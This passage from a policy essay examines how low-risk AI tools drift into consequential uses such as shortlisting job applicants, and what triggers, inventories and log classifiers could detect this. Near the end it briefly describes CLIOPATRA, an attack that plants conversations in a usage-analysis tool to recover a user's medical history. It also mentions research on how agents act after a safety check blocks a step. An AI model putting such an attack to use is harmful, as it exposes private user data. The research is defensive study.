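US device law also reduces unnecessary reviews by allowing some changes to be approved in advance. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each must pass, and their likely effect on risks and benefits. The maker can then release those changes without a new application.

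The AI Act has a similar exemption for changes planned in the original conformity assessment. A hospital or employer could likewise agree with its vendor that routine retraining does not reopen the tool's classification as long as the tool passes fixed tests. The FDA expects the changes in a plan to keep the device within its intended use, so the maker can't use a plan to get a new use approved in advance. The same limit makes sense for AI tiers, because use creep seldom depends on retraining.

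### Notice before a new use

A regulator can also name worrying uses in advance and require notice before anyone begins them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does this for chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act. EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* explains that the agency can designate a "significant new use" of a chemical by issuing a rule. It must consider the expected volume, whether the use would change the type of exposure or increase its size or duration, and how companies are likely to make, process, distribute and dispose of the chemical. Anyone who wants to make or process the chemical for that use must tell the EPA at least 90 days before starting and wait for the agency to finish its review.

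The EPA can do this even for a chemical that it has just found unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. It approves the planned uses and names other circumstances that would raise concern. An AI inventory could work the same way. The entry for the HR assistant might read "low-risk for writing and searching; reopen before anyone uses it to summarise, compare or rank people". The recruiters would then have had a written limit to notice in June, when they began to paste in CVs. Chemical sellers must also tell buyers that such a rule applies, so that the people using the product learn of the condition.

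EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2025) provides rare data on how often companies activate this kind of trigger. The agency has issued rules covering more than 1,000 chemicals. It received 7 notices in the 2020 fiscal year, 9 in each of the next two years, 23 in 2023 and 7 in 2024, a total of 55 in five years. The count alone doesn't show whether the number is low because the rules deter risky uses, because few companies wanted those uses anyway, or because some companies start without giving notice.

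Price may be part of the reason. The EPA estimates that a notice costs a large business about $45,000, including a $37,000 fee, and a small one about $14,500. A chemical company can plan for that cost, but a recruiter who faced even a small fraction of it would not report using an AI system on CVs. Notice of a new AI use should therefore be free and take minutes.

The EPA cannot designate a use as new if it is already under way. To stop companies from starting a use while a rule is pending, the agency sets the cut-off at the date it publishes the proposal. A company that starts the use after that date must stop when the rule takes effect and go through the review. The AI Act's protection for older high-risk systems has no early cut-off, so employers have until December 2027 to start using one and still qualify.

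Advance notice works well for planned changes, such as connecting an assistant to recruiting software. It works much less well for uses that develop through habit, because people have to recognise a new use before they can report it. Using a chemical in a new way takes equipment and purchase orders, but a recruiter can start using an assistant in a new way just by typing a different question.

### Thresholds and the banks

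Banks sort their statistical models by risk and monitor even the lowest-risk ones to some extent. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 letter SR 11-7. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It bases a model's "materiality" on its purpose and on its exposure, meaning how much the output matters to business decisions. A bank can measure exposure by, for instance, the size of the loan portfolio the model affects.

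For a model that a bank considers immaterial, the guidance suggests that it may be enough to identify the model and monitor its performance and any conditions that could make its use material. When a bank extends a model beyond its original use, the guidance recommends considering extra analysis of the new use and reviewing the existing controls.

The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that loan officers ask about applicants, although it tells banks to choose suitable controls for such tools themselves. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the US agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

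The UK equivalent, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), applies to firms permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. According to JD Supra's *The UK's Model Risk Management*, these firms should tier models by materiality and complexity and periodically validate the tiering. Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management* lists measures of materiality that would also serve as thresholds for AI, such as the number of customers affected and the model's influence on business decisions. Banks seldom publish their model inventories, so outsiders can't tell how often a model moves up a tier.

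A threshold is easy to monitor if the system already counts the relevant thing, and software can trigger a review without anyone having to report a change in use. But crossing a threshold doesn't prove that the tier is wrong, and small samples can cross one by chance. Suppose an office orders a review whenever reviewers agree with a tool in at least 95% of a month's cases, and their usual rate is a steady 93%. With 50 cases a month, chance alone would trigger a review in about 31% of months, or nearly four times a year. With 500 cases, it would do so in fewer than 5% of months.

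Each alarm also takes more staff time to check than an advert does, because the office has to compare decisions made with and without the tool. Thresholds are easy to avoid. Reviewers can overrule the tool on trivial points to stay below 95%, and a department can split its cases between two accounts to stay below a volume limit.

### Dates and the length of the gap

A scheduled review doesn't depend on any signal that a system's use has changed, so it is useful as a backstop for changes that go unrecorded, but those changes can go unnoticed until the next review.

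Suppose 5,000 people apply to a large employer each year, spread evenly, and its recruiters begin to rely on the assistant at a random time. On average, this happens halfway between two reviews. With yearly reviews, an average of six months would pass before the next review, and the recruiters would judge 2,500 people under the wrong tier in that time. With quarterly reviews, the average gap would be an eighth of a year, or 625 people.

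| Reviews | Average number judged under the wrong tier | Worst case | Staff time per year, at two hours a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2 hours |
| Quarterly | 625 | 1,250 | 8 hours |
| Monthly | 208 | 417 | 24 hours |

Moving from yearly to quarterly reviews takes six more hours and reduces the number of people judged without the checks that the higher tier requires by 1,875 on average. Moving from quarterly to monthly reviews takes 16 more hours and reduces that number by another 417. Many of these people would have had the same result with the checks.

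The table assumes that a review always finds the change. If each review has only a probability *p* of finding it, each miss adds a full interval to the delay, and the average delay is the interval multiplied by (1/*p* − ½). Quarterly reviews that find the change half the time would leave 1,875 people under the wrong tier. If they found it only 40% of the time, the figure would be 2,500, the same as for one reliable review a year. An employer that replaces a yearly HR interview with four quick forms may therefore gain nothing.

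If most of the 5,000 apply in September, an August review would catch anything that began in the spring before it affected many people.

A scheduled review is easy to trigger, but a manager can avoid it by ticking "no change". The time spent on reviews that find no change also grows with the number of AI uses in the inventory. The firm with 300 AI uses from the earlier example would spend 2,400 hours a year on quarterly reviews, or 600 on yearly ones. It would spend 780 hours if it reviewed 30 uses quarterly, in departments that make decisions about people, and the other 270 yearly. It should choose the 30 by department rather than by current tier, because a low-risk tool that has come to be used for consequential decisions will still be in the low tier until someone reclassifies it.

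### Small changes that add up

A review can also fail because it covers only what has changed since the last one. Schnurr raises this problem for the routine updates to high-risk systems that he would otherwise leave alone. As a backstop, he suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether a series of individually minor updates has added up to a substantial modification.

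Suppose a hiring tool's vendor updates it every month, and a change of more than three percentage points in the share of older applicants it recommends would require a new assessment. If each update lowers that share by one point, no update triggers a new assessment when the vendor compares it with the previous version, but after a year the share has fallen by 12 points. Even if each update were equally likely to raise or lower the share by one point, the total after 12 updates would be more than three points from the original about 39% of the time. The reviewer therefore has to compare the current version with the one originally assessed.

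According to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), UK bank supervisors already expect banks whose models recalibrate themselves to assess the cumulative change over a long enough period to see whether they need to intervene.

Schnurr adds that regulators should weigh the backstop against its compliance burden. Somebody has to keep the original version's results, run the comparison and defend the outcome even when nothing is wrong. A vendor could limit the work by saving a fixed set of test applications at the first assessment, running each year's version on them, and doing a full assessment only if the results had changed too much.

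His list of things that can change a system's risk extends beyond the model to new tools and data sources, and to changes in safety filters and human oversight. If a firm kept the same software but cut the time for reviewing each CV from ten minutes to two, a cumulative check that covered only the model would miss the change.

The proposal covers high-risk systems, which have an assessed version to compare with, but the method also works for a low-tier assistant with a clear inventory entry. Each step in the HR example was small, but a reviewer who compared December's use with the January entry would see that HR was now using a writing aid to choose whom to interview.

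### Complaints and incidents

The people affected by a decision have the strongest reason to question it, and their complaints can be an organisation's only sign of trouble. NHS England asks hospitals to report concerns about medical devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, and to record other safety concerns in their own incident systems.

Complaints can come quickly if enough people make them. If one applicant in 500 complained, the first complaint would arrive after about 500 applicants on average, compared with 625 for quarterly reviews. But an applicant who receives a standard rejection doesn't know that software chose the shortlist, so the complaint may be about something else. HR may also answer it without telling the person responsible for the tier. If only one in ten of these complaints reached that person, the average wait would be 5,000 applicants, or a full year.

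An incident is a poor first trigger for reopening a classification because someone has already been harmed. It can also take years to lead to change, as in Detroit, where police changed their face-recognition rules four years after wrongly arresting Robert Williams. Still, it is the hardest trigger for an organisation to avoid completely, because outsiders can take a complaint to a regulator, a court or a newspaper. Checking a single complaint usually takes little work, and an organisation can keep it that way by first asking whether staff used an AI system in the case and, if so, for what.

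### Tools for the review itself

False alarms are less of a burden if the reviewer can quickly work out what a new use implies. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM Research, describes a system that automates part of this work. Given a description of a use and a type of risk, such as unfair discrimination, the system searches published sources and produces a card with the evidence for and against the risk being relevant. People make the final judgment.

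The system was tested on 200 uses adapted from real AI incidents and 120 invented pairs of a use and a risk that did not apply to it. It missed 4 of the 200 real risks and wrongly flagged 33 of the 120 harmless pairs. When the claim was reworded to say that the risk did not apply, the system raised only 11 false alarms but missed 23 real risks. With the original wording, checking a harmless tool against all 24 risk types would produce between six and seven false flags on average. Three experts checked a sample of 50 outputs, and any two of them gave the same answer 72% of the time on average. The system also depends on the description it receives, so if the inventory still calls a tool a "writing aid" after its use has changed, the system will look up the risks of writing aids.

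AI agents add another difficulty, because an organisation that changes an agent's permissions may not be able to predict the effect from past records. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what would happen if a safety check refused an agent's risky step and let it try something else. A log of 7,200 past runs was not enough, because it contained no refusals and so did not show what the agent would do after one. They got the answer by restarting the agent from saved points in the blocked runs. They studied changes to an agent and its controls, not changes of purpose, but the lesson for triggers is that an organisation that wants to review an agent later has to decide beforehand what to record.

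### The HR assistant under all four families

The HR staff moved from adverts to CV summaries in June, to a comparison in September and to shortlists by December. The table shows when each trigger would have fired if the firm had set it up in January.

| Trigger | Condition | When it fires | Who acts on it | How it fails | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event: new purpose | Staff use the assistant on documents about named people | June | HR manager | Recruiters think of it as writing help | About two hours |
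| Event: new connection | Someone links it to the recruiting software | Never | IT department | Staff paste the CVs in by hand | Minutes |
| Event: marketing claim | The vendor advertises it for hiring | Never, if the vendor excludes hiring | IT or legal department | Staff need no advert to try it | Minutes |
| Threshold: volume | More than 50 CVs in a month | September at the latest | IT department, if it can count them | Staff use private accounts | An hour to ask HR about the files |
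| Threshold: agreement | At least 95% of interviews go to people the assistant chose | December | HR manager | Nobody keeps the assistant's list | Days, for a comparison with unaided choices |
| Date: quarterly review | The end of each quarter | End of June | IT department, by asking HR | HR answers "no change" | About two hours |
| Complaint | A rejected applicant asks who read the CV | Probably after December | HR manager | The reply leaves out the assistant | Under an hour |

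The June alarms might not have changed the tier, because people disagree about whether summaries are enough to raise it. The reviewer could reasonably have kept the low tier on the condition that recruiters still read every CV, and recorded that condition in the inventory. In September, the volume threshold and the quarterly review would have given the firm another chance to reconsider the tier, three months before the software began to pick the interviewees.

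Triggers based on software changes would not have fired, because nobody connected, bought or updated anything. For this firm, a sensible minimum is the sentence in the inventory naming the uses that reopen the classification, plus a quarterly conversation with HR. This would take about eight hours a year. Both depend on recruiters describing their work accurately. If they don't, the firm will need evidence of what they ask the assistant to do.

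## Monitoring that can detect a change of use

Even if recruiters answer "no change" at every review, the firm can still check what they ask the assistant to do. Someone usually has a record of those requests, but rarely the person who decides the assistant's risk tier.

### Who can see what

In the HR example, five parties each have some of the evidence. The model developer trains the underlying AI model, and the system vendor builds and sells the assistant, though one company may do both. The firm is the deployer. A regulator may supervise all three, and the applicants are affected by the outcome.

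| Party | Signals it may hold | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Chats in its own app; API logs, which record the requests other companies' software sends to the model | Which of a vendor's customers sent a request, and what they did with the answer |
| System vendor | Prompts, if its contracts let it look; databases that customers connect; the number of licences | Whether recruiters opened the original CVs |
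| Deployer | Job titles, connected databases, prompts if it keeps logs, override rates, the final decisions | What staff do in private accounts |
| Regulator | Registered purposes, complaints, incident reports, documents it demands | Everyday use |
| People affected | The decision, any reasons given, the result of an appeal | Whether software played a part |

The vendor's logs may contain the request for the best twelve applicants, and HR's calendar shows whom the recruiters interviewed. Someone has to compare the two to see that the assistant now picks the interviewees. Only the firm is likely to have access to both, and the EU's AI Act doesn't require it to compare them while the assistant is in a low-risk tier.

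Some signals are easier to check than prompts. A vendor can tell when a customer connects the assistant to a database of applicants, and a firm knows which licences belong to recruiters. Job titles matter because the same request can mean different things depending on who makes it. A job hunter who asks for a comparison of two CVs is probably choosing between drafts of their own, while a recruiter is probably choosing between candidates.

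A lack of complaints from the people affected is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If, as the nH Predict plaintiffs allege, very few patients appeal, an insurer that monitors only appeals would miss nearly every denial.

### How developers sort conversations without reading them

Model developers hold very large collections of chats, and several have published studies of them. Their researchers use language models to sort the conversations so that they don't have to read them.

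OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a random sample of about 1.1 million messages into fixed categories. After a program removed identifying details, a language model read each message with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation. It labelled whether the message was part of paid work, which of 24 topics it concerned, and whether the user wanted information, a finished product or neither. The researchers saw only the labels. To compare occupations, they used job data on about 130,000 users, held in a separate secure system that returned no results for groups of fewer than 100.

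Anthropic's tool, Clio, lets the categories emerge from the data. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
3. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group.
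5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any that contain private information.

Analysts see the titles, summaries and sizes of the groups. In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

That figure covers topics only, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing it for judgments about behaviour or emotions. Anthropic's instructions to the model favour catching harmful conversations over avoiding false alarms, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled something like "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same chats will also produce different groups. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends fixed categories with a "not applicable" option.

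In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that the mistake is hard to catch because nobody reads the chats. The researchers first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked there failed on real Claude traffic.

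### What the studies found

OpenAI told Becker's Hospital Review that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare (*40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports nearly two million messages a week about health insurance, including claims and billing. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) says some users want help appealing a denial.

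In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford group in Anthropic's pilot (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had a model rate the stakes of 249,834 Claude conversations by how hard the outcome would be to undo, how many people it would reach and how much damage an error could do. About a third had no task the model could rate. Of the rest, it rated 44% "consequential" and 12% "high-stakes", together about 37% of all conversations. Legal and financial guidance had the largest high-stakes share, at about 24%.

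Those labels are much broader than the risk tiers. For example, the study counts a school presentation on the Rohingya crisis as consequential because other people will see it and it affects a grade. The evidence that the model applied the labels correctly is also thin. For each question, the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on ten public conversations. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until all ten matched. They did not report agreement on a new set of conversations.

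Most of these studies also describe people dealing with their own affairs. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which covers 15,555 conversations in four countries, reports that 46% to 64% concerned the user's own health. Anthropic classified about 38,000 of 639,000 conversations from spring 2026 as requests for personal guidance. Of these, 27% were about health and 26% about careers, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Bad advice can seriously harm these users, but risk tiers mostly address the insurer who asks which claims to deny rather than the patient who asks how to fight a denial.

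Chatterji and colleagues found that making decisions and solving problems was among the five most common uses of ChatGPT at work in nearly all occupations. This makes it plausible that employers use it for consequential decisions, but it doesn't show how often anyone uses it to choose between job applicants.

### Why they would miss the HR assistant

The OpenAI study and Anthropic's published studies leave out chats from business plans, so the firm's chats would not be in the sample. Even if they were, the recruiters' move from adverts to CVs might not show, because OpenAI's topic list puts both editing a text and generating a summary under "Writing". Categories such as health or law describe the subject of a conversation, but a risk tier depends on what someone will do with the answer.

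Monitoring can also miss a change of use within a conversation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that uses OpenAI's topic list, assigned topics from only the first five exchanges of each conversation to limit cost. If a recruiter started by asking for help wording a job advert and asked for a shortlist of candidates in the eighth exchange, the study would record only the advert. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, but its tool assigns each conversation to one group.

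Privacy thresholds hide small teams. OpenAI's job data came in groups of at least 100 users, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports only on groups of more than 200. A team of six recruiters would fall far below either minimum. Anthropic plans to raise its own minimums substantially.

Finally, use creep is a change over time in one organisation, but most of these studies are snapshots of many unconnected users. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced a daily sample that can follow trends, but only across users as a whole. The company's help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, rules out analysing any particular customer. This restriction is partly a choice, because a developer can trace a pattern back to accounts. Anthropic's safety staff have used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts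 producing spam.

The method would suit a deployer better. A firm could run a classifier on its own logs to answer one fixed question, such as whether the user is asking the assistant to summarise, compare or rank named people, and count the answers by department each month.

### The base-rate problem

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose a large employer's staff have 100,000 sessions with an assistant each month, and 500 of them feed into consequential decisions. If a classifier catches 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it raises 450 correct flags and 1,990 false ones, so only about 18% of its flags are right. Checking all 2,440 at two minutes each would take about 81 hours a month.

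| Approach | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 450 | 1,990 | 18% | 50 |
| Second classifier on the flags, with independent errors | 405 | 40 | 91% | 95 |
| Second classifier that repeats half the false alarms | 405 | 995 | 29% | 95 |
| One classifier, on HR's sessions only | 450 | 30 | 94% | 50 |

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two language models given the same text may well make the same mistakes, as in the third row, so a person who knows the department would be a better second check.

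The last row assumes that the firm runs the classifier only on HR's 2,000 sessions, which include all 500 consequential ones. The classifier is no better than before, but a quarter of the sessions it checks are now consequential. However, the firm would miss a finance team that had started using the assistant on loan applications unless it ran the classifier there too.

Checking a random sample of the flags takes less time than checking them all, but it gives only an estimate of how many are correct. If a reviewer checks 200 of the 2,440 flags, about 37 will be correct, and the reviewer can estimate that about 320 to 580 of all the flags are correct. This takes under seven hours and is enough to show that staff use the assistant for consequential decisions. A random sample of 200 from all 100,000 sessions would be far less useful, because about 37% of such samples would contain no consequential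 sessions.

The classifier's misses are harder to find. The 50 missed sessions are among 97,560 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 200 unflagged sessions would include none of them about 90% of the time. A firm could instead plant test sessions of a known kind and see how many the classifier flags.

The firm can detect a change of use without identifying every session involved. Before anyone used the assistant for consequential decisions, the classifier would have flagged about 2,000 sessions a month by mistake. A rise to 2,440 would be about ten times the usual chance variation. But a classifier update could cause nearly the same rise by increasing the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.4%, so the firm should rerun the new version on old sessions before concluding that use has changed. Counts by department are easier to interpret. In the example, the share of HR's sessions that were flagged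 would rise from 2% to 24%, while every other department's share stayed the same.

Real events can be much rarer than 500 in 100,000. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, found severe potential to distort the user's grasp of reality in 0.076% of them. At that rate, only about 3% of the flags from the classifier in the example would be correct. Under a broad definition such as the Stanford labels, which count 37% of sessions as consequential or high-stakes, about 96% of flags would be correct, but the firm would have to review more than a third of its staff's sessions.

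### Inventories and what auditors found

Inventories of AI uses are the main monitoring tool that governments already have, and in the US federal government they are growing quickly. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 11 agencies whose reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Across the whole government, the total reached about 3,600 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

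Some agencies did not publish a list. The Small Business Administration had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to catch fraud in pandemic loans. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) found that the agency published its first inventory only in March 2026. Officials could not say why earlier ones were missing, because staff had left and records were lacking. The agency had an unpublished list of 21 uses for 2024, all of which it said it had since paused, ended or never deployed. Outsiders therefore had no earlier public list to compare with the 2026 inventory.

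The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had an inventory, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report from March, found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. The report counted 126 active uses in June 2025. Criminal investigators had left out several AI tools that gather online information for their cases. The inventory also omitted the biometric tools of ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, until the auditors pointed this out. Officials responsible for missing entries said they had not known that the rules covered contracted tools.

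The IRS developed a tool to help select tax returns for audits done for research. Two other units now use it to pick returns for audits of suspected non-compliance, and all three uses share a single inventory entry. GAO said that separate entries would let the agency judge whether each use is high-impact. IRS officials disagreed because the uses have a similar goal. GAO's report doesn't give the tool's tier, so it is unclear whether this is use creep, but the case shows how an inventory can stay formally complete while the use of a listed tool changes.

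Under IRS policy, staff were already supposed to update a tool's inventory entry when its purpose changed. The agency also had a team that checked entries with the people responsible, but suspended those reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts. New entries were also slow to appear. A tool that looks for possible insider threats began in November 2022 but wasn't added to the inventory until June 2025.

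The IRS accepted all of GAO's recommendations, and its February 2026 policy gives more detail on contracted tools. The policy also brings back expert review for high-impact uses, but a tool that staff have wrongly left in the low tier would not get that review.

The Netherlands has a similar gap. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only about 5% were in the public algorithm register. Later reviewers will therefore have no baseline for most of these systems.

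These audits found their errors by interviewing officials and reading documents as well as the inventories. An organisation can do this on a smaller scale by comparing its inventory with its contracts, its software licences and the databases connected to its AI tools. That would probably have found the IRS's contracted tools, but it would not have flagged the HR assistant, which has one licence and one entry that looks correct.

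### Objections to monitoring

#### It puts staff under surveillance

Prompt logs contain personal matters as well as work. An employee may have asked the assistant about an illness, a grievance or a job elsewhere. Staff who expect their manager to read the logs may move to private accounts, which the firm cannot monitor. The Melbourne and KPMG survey suggests that many employees already conceal some of their AI use.

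The usual reply is to report only totals by department, tell staff what the classifier looks for, and keep the results out of performance reviews. Keeping the results out of reviews also matters legally, because the AI Act lists systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. Using the classifier to judge individual recruiters could itself be a case of use creep.

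Totals protect privacy less in small teams. If a department has two recruiters, the firm can infer a lot about each of them from the department's total, so it would do better to ask them directly.

#### It exposes confidential information

Prompts often contain other people's private information, such as applicants' CVs or patients' notes. Users also reveal a lot about themselves. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes an audit of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations for health-related privacy risks, and one of its seven risk categories covers habits such as diet, exercise and sleep. Every extra system that processes these texts is another place they could leak from.

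Removing names and grouping conversations may not be enough to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. By planting conversations, the researchers recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack possible in principle but extremely difficult on the real system, because the attacker would have to get past random sampling, minimum group sizes and human review. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published results, and the team failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover an attacker who plants conversations.

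The attack relied on the summaries Clio writes for each group. A firm that runs a classifier on its own servers and keeps only monthly counts has no such summaries to leak. It still has to decide who may open a flagged session, and a hospital might reasonably limit that to staff who can already access the patient's record.

#### Developers can't see models that run locally

Developers receive no logs from open models, such as Whisper, that people run on their own computers. Developers can therefore monitor only the systems they host, and strict monitoring might push some users towards local models.

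Developers have no record of how a model is used when it runs locally, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. The firm can still keep logs on its own machines, and its IT department may notice the installation or the computing power a local model needs. If an employee runs a model on a personal laptop, neither the developer nor the firm has a record. The firm can then only examine the decisions, for instance by asking staff to explain a sample of them from the original documents.

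#### Small deployers can't afford it

Monitoring costs more in staff time than in computing. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a Clio run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In a firm with 2,000 sessions a month, ten of them consequential, the classifier from the example would raise about 49 flags a month, of which 40 would be false. Checking them at two minutes each would take about 20 hours a year, plus the time needed to set up the logs and agree the rules with staff.

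The quarterly conversation with HR suggested in the previous section takes eight hours a year and needs no logs. For a small firm it is the better first step, and a classifier is worth adding only where staff have reason to hide what they do or managers are too far away to see it. Vendors could make monitoring cheaper by offering customers a monthly count of sessions that involve named people, since they would have to build the feature only once. Some may prefer not to know, though, because evidence of high-risk use could count against them.
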